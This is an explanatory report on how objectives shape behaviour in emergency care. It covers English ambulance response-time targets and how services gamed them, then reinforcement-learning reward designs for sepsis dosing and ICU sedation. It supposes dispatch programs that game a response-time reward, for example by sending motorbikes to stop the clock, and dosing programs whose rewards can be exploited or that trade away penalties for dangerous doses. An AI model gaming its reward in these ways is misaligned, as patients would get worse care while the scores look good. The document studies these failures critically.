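For most emergencies, there is no reliable curve relating response time to survival. Turner, Jacques and colleagues (2017) reviewed the research in *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2* and found no good evidence that faster responses reduce deaths among emergency patients in general, or in life-threatening conditions other than cardiac arrest. In a British study of 12,319 patients with apparently life-threatening emergencies, researchers adjusted for differences between patients and services and found no difference in deaths when the response took longer than eight minutes. Because dispatchers try to reach the sickest patients first, incomplete adjustment can hide a real benefit, but these studies don't support applying the cardiac-arrest curve to all patients.

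HealthDay's *When Every Minute Counts, More 911 Callers Are Waiting For Help* (2026) describes a Washington Post analysis of 173 million American emergency calls. In suspected cardiac arrests in 2025, about 14% of patients died at the scene when the ambulance came within five minutes, 52% when it took up to 10 minutes and nearly 67% when it took up to 20. The analysis doesn't show that the delay caused the deaths, because long waits are more common in rural areas, where patients may also differ in age, health and the chance that someone saw them collapse. Many patients who leave the scene alive later die in hospital, so these figures aren't comparable with the Ontario function.

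Saving lives is also only part of an ambulance's job. Someone with a broken hip will probably survive a three-hour wait, but will spend it frightened and in pain. A stroke patient may survive a delay but never speak normally again. An objective that counts only survivors gives little or no priority to reaching either patient quickly.

### What England's eight-minute target led services to do

England had judged its ambulance services by response times since 1974. By 2017, the national target was to reach 75% of calls in the two "Red" categories within eight minutes. Red calls made up half of the total, and the other half, called "Green", had no national target. The clock stopped when the first responder sent by the service arrived, even if their vehicle couldn't carry a patient.

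NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017), a letter from its medical director to the health secretary, describes how response-time targets affected ambulance dispatch. For most calls, the clock started within 60 seconds, whether or not the call handler knew what was wrong. Dispatchers often sent several vehicles to the same patient in the hope that one would arrive in time, and services called back one in four ambulances before they reached the scene. Dispatchers also sent paramedics on motorbikes, who could stop the clock for a stroke patient but couldn't take the patient to a stroke unit. According to NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017), more than a million patients a year had a "hidden wait" for a second vehicle after the service had met its target. Some patients in the less urgent Green category, who were often frail and elderly, waited six hours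 or more.

The West Midlands ambulance service could once stop the response-time clock when a defibrillator was available in case the patient needed it. In January 2016, clarified rules required the defibrillator to be at the patient's side, and the service's measured performance fell by 1%.

These practices are reward hacking by people instead of by a trained program. Each improved or protected the score, and some made patients wait longer for the vehicle they needed. Services still missed the target. In July 2017, they reached 67.9% of the most urgent calls (Red 1) within eight minutes, according to NHS England (2017), and by then four of the eleven services no longer reported the figure.

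### New categories, clock rules and dispatch

The Ambulance Response Programme, which NHS England set up in 2015, tested a replacement, and all services in mainland England had adopted it by November 2017. The old and new standards were:

| Category | Share of calls | Target | What stops the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: Red 1 | 3% | 75% within 8 minutes | First responder |
| Old: Red 2 | 47% | 75% within 8 minutes | First responder |
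| Old: Green | 50% | None | First responder |
| New: Category 1, life-threatening | 8% | Average 7 minutes, 90% within 15 | First responder |
| New: Category 2, emergency | 48% | Average 18 minutes, 90% within 40 | Vehicle that takes the patient to hospital |
| New: Category 3, urgent | 34% | 90% within 2 hours | Vehicle that takes the patient to hospital |
| New: Category 4, less urgent | 10% | 90% within 3 hours | Vehicle that takes the patient to hospital |

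If a motorbike reaches a stroke patient after 7 minutes and an ambulance arrives after 45, the new rules record a 45-minute response, where the old rules recorded 7 minutes. The first responder still stops the clock if a Category 2 or 3 patient doesn't need to go to hospital.

Call handlers also now begin with three questions about consciousness and breathing, and send a vehicle at once if the answers suggest a cardiac arrest. For calls outside Category 1, they then have up to 240 seconds to find out what is wrong before the response-time clock starts.

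In the trial, doctors and other specialists defined the categories partly by how much delay matters. A delay of one minute is likely to affect the outcome in Category 1, as is an extra 15 minutes in Category 2, while an hour or more might affect it in Category 3. The categories therefore work as a rough set of curves relating delay to outcome for different conditions, which Erkut and colleagues lacked. Category 3 also explicitly includes problems that need treatment to relieve suffering, such as pain, so a patient with a broken bone now counts towards a target, although one that allows a longer wait.

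The new targets also have gaps. Whether a service meets a limit for 90% of calls doesn't depend on how late the slowest tenth are, so a Category 3 patient who has already waited more than two hours could wait another four without changing the result. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme Review* (2018) recommended adding a 60-minute average for Category 3 and counting the calls that take two or three times the limit. It also recommended that defibrillators should no longer stop the response-time clock.

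Under the new clock rule, a service also gets no credit for sending a nearby paramedic by car to relieve a Category 2 patient's pain if an ambulance later takes the patient to hospital. American payment rules create a stronger incentive to favour transport over care at the scene. HealthDay reports that in most states, public and private insurance plans pay an ambulance service only if it takes the patient to hospital, however much care the crew gives at the scene.

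### How well the reform worked

The best evidence concerns the extra time for questioning callers. Turner and colleagues, independent evaluators commissioned by NHS England, compared ambulance services that piloted the extra time with services that had not yet tried it, from October 2014 to April 2016. The share of Red 2 calls reached within eight minutes rose by 6.6 percentage points in the pilot services relative to the others, with no change for Red 1 calls.

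That figure makes the pilots look better than they were for patients, because their clock could start up to two minutes later. Turner and colleagues reply that the pilots also waited longer before sending anyone, so the later start gave them no advantage. But patients wait from the moment of the call, and measured from then, the median wait for Red 2 patients did not change. The slowest responses did improve, with the time taken to reach 95% of Red 2 patients falling by nearly three minutes. For the lower-priority Green 2 calls, the median wait rose by about two and a half minutes.

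The clearest gain was fewer wasted journeys. Ambulance services in the pilots assigned 60 fewer vehicles per 1,000 Red 2 calls and 120 fewer per 1,000 Green 2 calls. Turner and colleagues estimated that the same change across England would free vehicles about 10,000 times a week.

The evidence for the new categories is weaker. Three services tried them, but Turner and colleagues had no comparison group because the old and new categories don't match. They conclude that they cannot say the new model is better or worse than the old one, "only that it is different." In practice, the first version also put more than 70% of calls in a single "Amber" group, which gave dispatchers too little help in deciding whom to reach first, so the team redrew the categories.

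The West Midlands service shows the trade-off. It had performed more consistently on the eight-minute target than any other service in the country, partly because it sent out vehicles before anyone knew how urgent a call was. It stopped sending vehicles so early and moved towards ambulances that can both treat and carry patients. After the new categories arrived, the share of its most urgent calls reached within eight minutes fell before levelling off (that category had also grown, which made the old standard harder to meet). But its Category 2 patients likely to need transport waited 11.5 minutes on average, compared with 16 in Yorkshire and 21 in the South West.

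NHS England predicted that earlier recognition of cardiac arrest would save up to 250 lives a year, but this figure was projected from London data, not observed. The programme also reported no safety incidents attributable to the changes in 14 million calls. This is reassuring about obvious failures, but the finding relies largely on services identifying and investigating their own incidents, and they could miss a small increase in risk spread over many patients.

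After the national roll-out, NHS England's 2018 review found that most callers' waits for an ambulance and times to reach hospital had changed very little. That first winter, average Category 2 waits ranged from under 8 minutes in one service to almost 35 in another, and only five of the ten services met the 18-minute average target. More people may also have been ringing back to ask where their ambulance was, which delays answering new calls. Changing the target reduced waste, but services still had too few ambulances for a bad winter.

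Recent results are mixed. *East of England Ambulance Service cuts response times by six minutes* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the service shortened its Category 2 response times and met national targets for the first time since the pandemic. The Category 2 target was probably the looser interim average that the NHS set after the pandemic, not the original 18 minutes. Demand has kept growing. October 2026 was the busiest month on record for ambulance crews, with 28,046 incidents a day, 7.7% more than a year earlier (NHS England, *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand*). *NHS in Crisis Before Winter Has Even Begun* (Trust the Evidence, 2026), a commentary published that November, describes response times across England as worsening again.

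The response target still doesn't count the time patients wait outside a hospital, because the clock stops when the ambulance reaches them. LBC's *Thousands of patients left waiting in ambulances during summer heatwaves* reports that on 29 June 2026, 1,974 patients in England, 14% of the day's handovers, waited more than an hour for hospital staff to take over their care. These waits affect the target only indirectly, because an ambulance in a queue can't answer the next call.

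### Severity in automated dispatch

A program trained to dispatch ambulances using the old target would probably repeat the old habits. If it earned one point for each call that any vehicle reached within eight minutes, it could raise its score by sending motorbikes to stroke patients. Reaching a patient who had already waited nine minutes would earn no points, so the program would serve newer calls first.

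Suppose one ambulance is free and two people have called. A man's heart has stopped, and the ambulance would reach him 9 minutes after his call. A woman has broken her hip, and it would reach her in 7. The program earns a point only for reaching the woman, so it sends the ambulance to her. If the reward were the chance of survival, the program would send it to the man, because the Ontario function gives him a 4.6% chance at 9 minutes and the woman will almost certainly live either way. But the program would then also gain nothing by sending the ambulance to her afterwards, and in a busy city she may keep waiting while it goes to other calls with a small chance of saving a life.

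Adding a weight for pain would help her, but someone would have to decide how many hours of pain equal a 4.6% chance of survival. A priority rule avoids that comparison by sending the ambulance to the man first, and a limit on waiting can keep her from being passed over all night. If too few ambulances are free to meet both rules, the service still has to decide which one to break.

All of this depends on knowing how ill each patient is. In the first phase of the English trial, only 16% of the calls that services treated as Red 1 were cardiac arrests. Ambulance staff said the rest included many people who were unconscious and breathing noisily, some of them drunk. If a call has a 16% chance of being a cardiac arrest, reaching it in 9 minutes has about a 0.7% chance of saving a life, compared with 4.6% if it were certain to be one. The triage software also affects priority. Yorkshire's system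 put 11.2% of calls in Category 1, while the West Midlands and the South West put 6% to 7% in that category, so similar patients may have received different priorities in different regions.

A model trained on past calls to recognise severe cases could reduce these errors, but developers would need to choose carefully what it predicts. If it learns to predict the categories that call handlers assigned, it will repeat their mistakes. A model trained to predict deaths may repeat the asthma error from Pittsburgh and rate a condition as safe because crews had always hurried to it. The training records would need to include how quickly help came and what the crew did.

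The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set their priorities. High-risk systems are subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

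## Sepsis treatment rewarded for survival

Erkut and colleagues wanted ambulance planners to count survivors instead of prompt arrivals. Intensive care researchers also chose survival as the goal when they trained programs to treat sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Rewarding survival makes sense because most patients want it and hospitals record it reliably. But some patients die after they or their families ask doctors to stop treatment, and a program that learns only from measurements, doses and deaths can't distinguish them from patients whose treatment failed.

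Researchers trained and tested all the dosing policies below on past records, without treating anyone on a program's advice.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis can lower blood pressure until organs fail. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and, if those aren't enough, with *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, gives the traditional target as a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. It adds that a single target probably doesn't suit every patient and that doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

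Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to learn doses of fluid and vasopressor from patient records. Their system, the AI Clinician, used the records of 17,083 adults in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care in Boston. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a later study of the system, the developers split each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 *states*, which group patients in similar condition. In each state, the system chooses one of 25 actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels.

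The reward comes only at the end of the record. It is positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if not, and Komorowski and colleagues give the possible totals as −100 to +100. If a treatment gives a patient probability *p* of surviving, its expected score (ignoring any discount for delay) is

100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100.

Each percentage point of survival is therefore worth 2 points, and nothing else is worth anything.

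Komorowski and colleagues estimated that the program's choices had a reliably higher value, on average, than the doctors' choices. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doctors gave doses that matched the program's. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* notes that the program generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave.

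The link between lower mortality and doses that match the program's advice is weaker evidence than it seems, because useless advice could produce it. Suppose a program recommends a moderate dose for every patient. Clinicians give moderate doses to patients who are fairly easy to treat, most of whom live, and very large doses to patients whose blood pressure collapses, many of whom die. Mortality is then lowest where the doses match, although the program has contributed nothing. Researchers can adjust for how ill each patient was, but only as far as the records capture it.

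### What a survival score leaves out

In a hypothetical example, one treatment gives a patient a 60% chance of survival and about five days on a ventilator. Another gives her a 61% chance and about five weeks. The treatments score 20 and 22, so the program picks the longer one for every patient like her. Some patients would agree with that choice, but the program would make it even for someone who had said she wouldn't accept weeks on a ventilator.

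All survivors also receive the same score. A man who goes home and a man who will need dialysis and nursing care for the rest of his life each score +100, as does a patient who dies on day 91. A woman who refuses further treatment and dies without distress scores −100, the same as one who dies because a doctor gave her the wrong dose. Pain isn't part of the reward, though researchers working on sedation have included it in theirs.

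### Comfort care in the training records

*Comfort care* aims to relieve symptoms when doctors, patients and families have stopped trying to prolong life. Doctors may then stop vasopressors or let them run out, even though the patient's blood pressure is falling. Hospitals differ widely in how often they withdraw life-sustaining treatment. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) cites a review in which the share of intensive-care deaths that followed such withdrawal ranged from 0% to 84%.

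Suppose a hospital treats 100 moderately ill patients and 100 severely ill ones. Five of the moderately ill patients and 40 of the severely ill ones are receiving comfort care and get no vasopressor. Doctors are trying to save the rest, and give them 8 units each in the moderate group and 10 in the severe group. The average dose is then 7.6 units in the moderate group and 6 in the severe group. A program that learns to copy doctors by minimizing squared error, and has no data on who is receiving comfort care, will recommend each group's average. It will therefore give sicker patients a lower dose, even though the doctors gave sicker patients a higher dose when trying to save them.

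A program rewarded for survival is likely to err the other way. Suppose 24 of the 60 severely ill patients on full treatment survive, and none of those on comfort care do. Recorded survival is then 40% with 10 units of the drug and 0% with none. The program attributes the whole difference to the drug, even if the drug did very little, and may recommend it too strongly, including for patients who have refused it.

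According to *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), the AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment, but some remained and distorted what the program learned. Even complete exclusion would leave a problem, because a program trained without these patients can't recognize one at the bedside and will recommend doses as if the patient wanted full treatment. Two newer studies of sepsis rewards, *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026), don't list comfort care among their exclusions.

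### An audit of an imitating program

Ren and Liao looked for the effect of comfort care in a trained program. Their paper, written for the 2026 symposium of the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), compares two programs trained on MIMIC-III. One is a decision transformer, the kind of network that Su, Deng and Sun used for traffic signals. It learns to copy doctors' doses using the last 24 hours of measurements and earlier doses. The other does not use earlier doses, and it learns from a reward as well as from what doctors did.

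The imitator did better on the usual tests. Its squared error was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for the alternative, and its estimated value was slightly higher, at 65.3 against 63.4. Ren and Liao then tested how each program responded to lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Guidelines recommend using lactate to guide treatment in septic shock, so a higher reading should generally lead to more support. The researchers set the lactate values in the patients' records to 15 levels, from well below average to far above, left everything else as recorded, and measured how much treatment each program recommended.

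The alternative program recommended steadily more treatment as lactate rose, ending about 10% above where it started. The imitator's recommendations fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered at the highest levels. The rank correlation between lactate and treatment was +1.00 for the alternative and −0.67 for the imitator. Ren and Liao call the imitator's pattern *toxic mimicry* and attribute it to comfort care.

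The explanation is plausible, but Ren and Liao inferred it. The records have no labels for the goal of a patient's care, and they didn't retrain the imitator without comfort-care patients to see whether the pattern disappeared. They also say their data pipeline follows the AI Clinician's. If they kept its exclusions, few comfort-care patients should have been left, unless the exclusions missed many.

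The lactate test has other weaknesses. It measures fluid and vasopressor together, so it doesn't show which one the imitator cut, although the abstract describes a cut in vasopressor. Raising lactate without changing blood pressure or earlier doses also creates combinations that few real patients have. The results come from one training run of each program, the one with the lowest error out of five.

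A second test examined only vasopressor doses. As blood pressure fell, the alternative program raised the dose faster if heart rate and lactate were also rising. The imitator's recommendations were nearly the same whether or not they were rising. When Ren and Liao ran both programs on MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same hospital, the imitator recommended less vasopressor for patients who also had these other signs of shock than for those with only low blood pressure. This supports the claim that the imitator responds wrongly to worsening illness, whatever the cause.

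The alternative's better result is harder to explain because the programs differ in several ways. Ren and Liao partly credit a weighting step meant to reduce the influence of comfort care. But the weight is 1 divided by the estimated probability of the doctor's action, so it favours rare actions. If withdrawal is less common than continued treatment for patients in a given condition, the step gives withdrawal more influence. Hiding the earlier doses may have helped more, because the program then can't simply continue a dose reduction that a doctor began.

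### Penalties for dangerous doses

Festor and colleagues, at Imperial College London and the University of York, kept the AI Clinician's survival reward and added penalties. Clinicians on the team first defined four situations in which a dose would be clearly too low or too high. The definitions use mean arterial pressure and *central venous pressure*, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which roughly indicates whether a patient has too little or too much fluid.

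| Patient's condition | Dose that counts as dangerous | How often doctors gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Arterial pressure 55 or below, low venous pressure | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Arterial pressure 75 or above, high venous pressure, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

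Festor and colleagues then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous dose, a figure they reached by trial and error. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors had chosen a dangerous dose 21,489 times. The original AI Clinician would have done so 20,079 times and the retrained one 18,929 times. Festor and colleagues report this as a 12% reduction from the doctors' figure, but the original program had already achieved about half of that reduction. The penalty reduced the program's own dangerous choices by only 1,150, or about 6%.

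The size of the penalty may partly explain this. If the final reward still runs from −100 to +100, a 30-point penalty is equivalent to 15 percentage points of survival, so a dangerous dose that seems to raise survival by 20 percentage points still has the higher expected reward. Grouping patients may weaken the penalty further. If one patient in ten in a state has a blood pressure below 55, the average penalty for withholding treatment in that state is 3 points, equivalent to 1.5 percentage points of survival. The program makes one recommendation for the whole state, so it may withhold treatment from all ten.

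The estimated value of the retrained policy was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors. Festor and colleagues point out that the penalties themselves lower the new score, so some drop is expected. On a scale from −100 to +100, the original's 99.5 would mean that 99.75% of patients survive, which no change in fluids and vasopressors could plausibly achieve in severe sepsis. These estimates are poor evidence that either policy would save more patients than doctors do.

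The count of dangerous doses given by doctors also needs careful interpretation. Festor and colleagues note that some of these doses were probably deliberate, such as high doses of vasopressor for patients with certain kinds of bleeding around the brain. Some of the patients with untreated low pressure were near the end of life. But the doctors' dangerous choices at low pressure were associated with lower organ failure scores and lower lactate, which suggests that doctors often tolerated a low reading in someone who otherwise seemed fairly well. The penalty treats all of these cases as errors, even when the program leaves low blood pressure untreated in a patient on comfort care, who may have asked for that.

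### Reward terms written by a language model

Xu and colleagues replaced the survival reward with one that pays for improvement along the way and charges for treatment. Their system, medR, gives a language model a statistical summary of each measurement in the records, including how often it is missing and how closely it tracks deaths and doses. The model chooses the important measurements over several runs, and clinicians check the ones it picks most often. It then writes the reward function as computer code. The reward at each step has the form

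γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ × (cost of the treatment).

Φ is a health score, γ slightly discounts the future, and λ is the weight on treatment. The health score adds up how close each measurement is to a healthy value, gives older measurements less weight, and shrinks over time to discourage long stays. Xu and colleagues call the three aims survival, confidence and competence.

Suppose γ is 1 and λ is 0.1. A gentle treatment with a cost of 0.2 and an aggressive one with a cost of 0.8 both raise a patient's health score from 0.5 to 0.6. The rewards are 0.08 and 0.02, so the program chooses the gentle one. If the aggressive treatment raised the score to 0.7 instead, its reward would be 0.12 and the program would choose it. This reward accounts for treatment burden, which the AI Clinician's reward did not. But the cost measures only how much treatment the patient receives, so it is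 the same for someone who wants everything possible and someone who has asked to stop.

Because fresh measurements count for more, a new reading can produce a reward even if the patient hasn't changed. A heart-rate score of 0.8 adds only 0.4 to the health score if the reading is old enough to count at half weight. A new reading with the same value adds 0.8, so the program receives a reward of 0.4. The program doesn't order tests, but doctors may take new readings after they change a dose, and the program would then be rewarded as if the dose had helped.

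The language model writes several candidate rewards, and medR picks one by checking how well each agrees with three measures computed from the records. The survival measure gives a patient 1 point for surviving, plus the fraction of the stay in which a standard organ-failure score remained close to its value at admission. Xu and colleagues describe the second part as a check for worsening, but it penalizes change in either direction, so a patient who recovers quickly can lose as much credit as one who deteriorates. The survival measure also treats a death under comfort care the same as any other death.

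medR was tested on 7,501 sepsis patients and on two other tasks, ventilation and dialysis. Its policies' estimated scores were 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% higher than the clinicians' on the three tasks. These percentages compare scores, so they don't mean that 77% more patients would survive. The estimates come from *weighted importance sampling*, which gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. When few patients received such treatment, the estimate can depend on a handful of them.

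### Preferences from discharge summaries

Tan and colleagues looked for the missing information in discharge summaries, where doctors describe how a patient responded, what went wrong and what condition the patient left in. They used 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5:

| Score | Course described in the summary |
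|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a sudden or early collapse that treatment might have prevented |
| 2 | Death after a long or unavoidable decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting harm, or discharge to a hospice or comfort care |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries. The language model gave the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time. Nearly all disagreements were by one point. The model therefore applies the scale about as consistently as clinicians do, though much of the agreement probably comes from the easy step of identifying which patients died. The comparison also can't show whether the scale is good, because the clinicians had to use it too.

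The scores then determine which patient in each pair is preferred, much as simulated judges did in the traffic and insulin repairs. A neural network learns a reward for each combination of condition and dose, so that patients with higher scores have higher total rewards. A pair's weight is the difference in score times the relevance ratings of the two patients' summaries. These ratings run from 0 to 1 and are higher for summaries with more information about sepsis treatment. A pair scored 5 and 2, with ratings of 0.9 and 0.8, has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 2.16. A pair scored 4 and 3, with both ratings at 0.5, has a weight of 0.25.

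The learned reward correlated more strongly with recovery than a survival-only reward did. The correlation with days alive without organ support in the first week was 0.48 for the learned reward and 0.38 for the survival-only reward. For a score based on where the patient went after discharge, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.41. The survival-only reward correlated more strongly with death (−0.64 against −0.57).

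To compare dosing policies, Tan and colleagues measured how far doctors' doses had departed from each policy's recommendations, and whether patients did worse where the gap was wider. They adjusted for age, initial severity and other illnesses. These are the changes that went with an increase of one standard deviation in the gap:

| Outcome | Policy from summaries | Policy from survival only | Random policy |
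|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of death in hospital | +62% | +65% | −1% |
| Days without organ support (of 7) | −0.84 | −0.62 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock ended | +7.8 | +5.1 | −4.2 |
| Fluid per four hours (mL) | +61 | +18 | +15 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that their policy does about as well on mortality and is more closely associated with recovery and lighter treatment. The pattern held in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, with smaller differences. The researchers state that these are associations.

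But the outcomes partly measure the doses. A patient on vasopressors doesn't count as free of organ support, and by definition shock isn't over until the drug stops. A policy that never recommended treatment could therefore look good on every row of the table. The gap between its dose and the doctors' dose would equal whatever the doctors gave, so patients with wide gaps would tend to have more fluid, fewer days without support and longer shock. They would also tend to die more often, because sicker patients get more treatment. The new policy favours minimal treatment for less severely ill patients, so some of its advantage may come from this effect.

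The random policy was meant to rule out such problems. In Boston, the gap between the doses patients received and the random doses had almost no association with death, but in Amsterdam a wider gap was associated with 27% higher odds of death. Random advice can't have helped anybody, so the association reflects something about the patients.

The five-point scale captures much more than survival, but it ranks every patient who leaves hospital alive above every patient who dies there. Suppose a woman with advanced cancer and sepsis declines further intensive care, and a palliative team keeps her comfortable until she dies on the ward. She scores at most 2, but she would score 3 if she moved to a hospice and died there the next day. The difference reflects where she died, which may depend on whether the hospice had a bed. A man who leaves hospital permanently dependent on a ventilator also scores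 3, so he ranks above the woman who died on the ward, even if he had said he would never want to live that way.

The order of the two lowest scores raises a similar problem. A death after weeks of unsuccessful treatment ranks above a quick one, on the assumption that an early collapse may have been preventable. That makes sense for judging the quality of medical care, but some patients would prefer the quicker death. The study also left out stays of more than 21 days, which excluded many of the patients who endured the most treatment.

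A summary may mention that a patient chose comfort care, which the records of doses do not show. A better scale could use this information to score such patients on whether their care followed their wishes and relieved their symptoms, and to compare them only with each other. The dosing program would still need the patient's choice as an input when it makes a recommendation, but none of the 48 variables it receives records that choice.

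### Penalties the program can outweigh

In the September review *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) argues that designers in high-stakes care shouldn't represent hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, "because optimization can trade them away." Zhao doesn't test this, but the retrained AI Clinician fits the argument well. Its designers penalized certain doses they called obviously dangerous, and the program still chose them 18,929 times.

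Raising the penalty from 30 points to 201 would work for a program that examines each patient separately. Survival can change the final score by at most 200 points, so no gain in survival could outweigh a dose that was certain to incur the penalty. But in a program that averages over a state, if only one patient in ten meets the condition, the average penalty is about 20 points, and an apparent survival gain of more than 10 percentage points outweighs it. A rule that checks each patient's own blood pressure and blocks the dose avoids this problem.

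Xu and colleagues describe medR's penalty for treatment as part of a constrained problem, in which the program improves health while keeping toxicity under a limit. With a fixed λ, however, the penalty is an ordinary weighted term, and a large enough improvement in the health score can outweigh it. Zhao points out that even a true constraint may not be enough if it limits only *average* harm and a rare violation is severe. Designers may therefore need to block some actions individually.

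A hard rule can also do more harm than a penalty when its condition is incomplete. "Always treat a mean pressure below 55" would protect a patient the staff had overlooked, but it would also force vasopressors on one who had refused them. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear threshold for low blood pressure, and their list of dangerous doses has exceptions. Such thresholds are better suited to warnings that a doctor can override. A patient's recorded refusal is a stronger candidate for a hard exclusion, since a higher chance of survival doesn't cancel it. The system must then receive the refusal, and any later change of mind, as inputs.

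Zhao also wants researchers to report how much a policy changes when they alter the weights in its reward. If a small change produces a very different policy, researchers have found a problem with the objective and not yet a treatment. In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup make the related proposal that researchers benchmark and publish reward designs as contributions in their own right.

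### Evidence from prospective use

The review's evidence ladder has six steps: defining the problem, checking what the records can reveal, estimating a policy's value, stress testing, prospective study, and monitoring after deployment. Neither the AI Clinician nor any of its three repairs has reached prospective study. Zhao describes healthcare reinforcement learning in general as having many policies but little evidence about interventions. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, likewise finds that most evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment is retrospective.

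In its announcement of the AI Clinician, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Imperial said the team planned to try the system in UK hospitals. Four years later, the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) described the next stage as tests in a simulated intensive care unit, where researchers could watch doctors use the system without risk to patients. Another experiment measured how the system's advice affected doctors' prescriptions in 24 patient scenarios.

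A randomized experiment with a larger group suggests that advice that looks good on paper may not be enough to improve physicians' decisions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical-care physicians six written cases with AI information in one of three designs. The physicians' decisions moved towards the AI's advice but didn't change significantly in quality. The physicians improved on poor advice more easily when they saw it directly, with fewer options. The experiment involved no patients, so it measured the AI's influence on doctors rather than its effect on survival.

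Sepsis alerts have stronger evidence from real hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes a study of an alert called TREWS that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. Prompt responses may have been more common on better-staffed wards or for patients with clearer symptoms, so the alert may not account for the whole difference. An alert only prompts a clinician to look at the patient, who can then say what treatment they want, while a dosing program has to get that information some other way.

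Tan and colleagues suggest silent deployment as an early step for their system, which would run on live patient data without showing clinicians its recommendations. Researchers could then count how often it recommends more vasopressor for patients who have already chosen comfort care.

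## Pain relief and survival in intensive-care sedation

A sepsis program rewarded only for survival is not rewarded for relieving pain. Programs that dose sedatives and painkillers have been rewarded for steady vital signs, calm patients or low pain scores, but not for survival. In 2026, two researchers in Barcelona trained one dosing policy to reduce pain alone and another to reduce both pain and deaths, then compared them. All the results below for dosing programs come from past records.

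Patients on ventilators usually need two kinds of drug. *Analgesics* relieve pain, and the main ones in intensive care are opioids such as morphine and fentanyl. *Sedatives* make patients calm or unconscious, which helps them tolerate a breathing tube. Propofol, a common sedative, does not relieve pain, according to *Brazilian recommendations of mechanical ventilation 2013. Part I*, so a patient on propofol can lie still while in pain. Too much of an opioid can stop a patient's breathing, and excessive sedation can keep the patient on a ventilator longer.

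### What earlier programs rewarded

Many early programs were designed to reach a target reading on a monitor. A 2020 review, *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, describes six studies of propofol dosing that measured sedation by the *bispectral index*, which a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical activity.

Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, trained a program to decide every ten minutes whether a patient should be on a ventilator and which of four levels of sedation to give. The program was rewarded for steady vital signs and successful removal of the breathing tube, and penalised for time on the ventilator. Yu, Ren and Dong (2020), in *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, kept this reward and added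 a second aim of matching the doctors' choices.

*Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2021) describes a program that doses propofol and fentanyl. Its reward is based on light sedation and a blood pressure between 65 and 85, with a small penalty for using the drugs. The program is rewarded only in hours when the patient moves closer to these targets, so it gets no reward for keeping a patient on target, just as it gets none when a patient gets worse. *Reinforcement Learning Approach to Sedation and Delirium Management*, by the same researchers, describes a later program that is also rewarded for the absence of delirium (acute confusion), but neither program's reward includes pain.

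*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Critical Care Pain Management with Morphine* (Lopez-Martinez, Eschenfeldt and colleagues, 2019) uses data from 6,843 hospital admissions and gives pain, heart rate and breathing rate one third of the reward each. The pain term runs from +1 for no pain to −1 for the worst possible pain. The breathing term is close to +1 between 12 and 20 breaths a minute and falls towards −1 outside that range. It is already −0.96 at 8 breaths a minute and reaches −1 when a patient has stopped breathing, so the reward barely separates a warning sign from an emergency. The paper compares the program's doses with doctors' doses but does not estimate the program's effect on patients, and it describes the work as an illustrative example.

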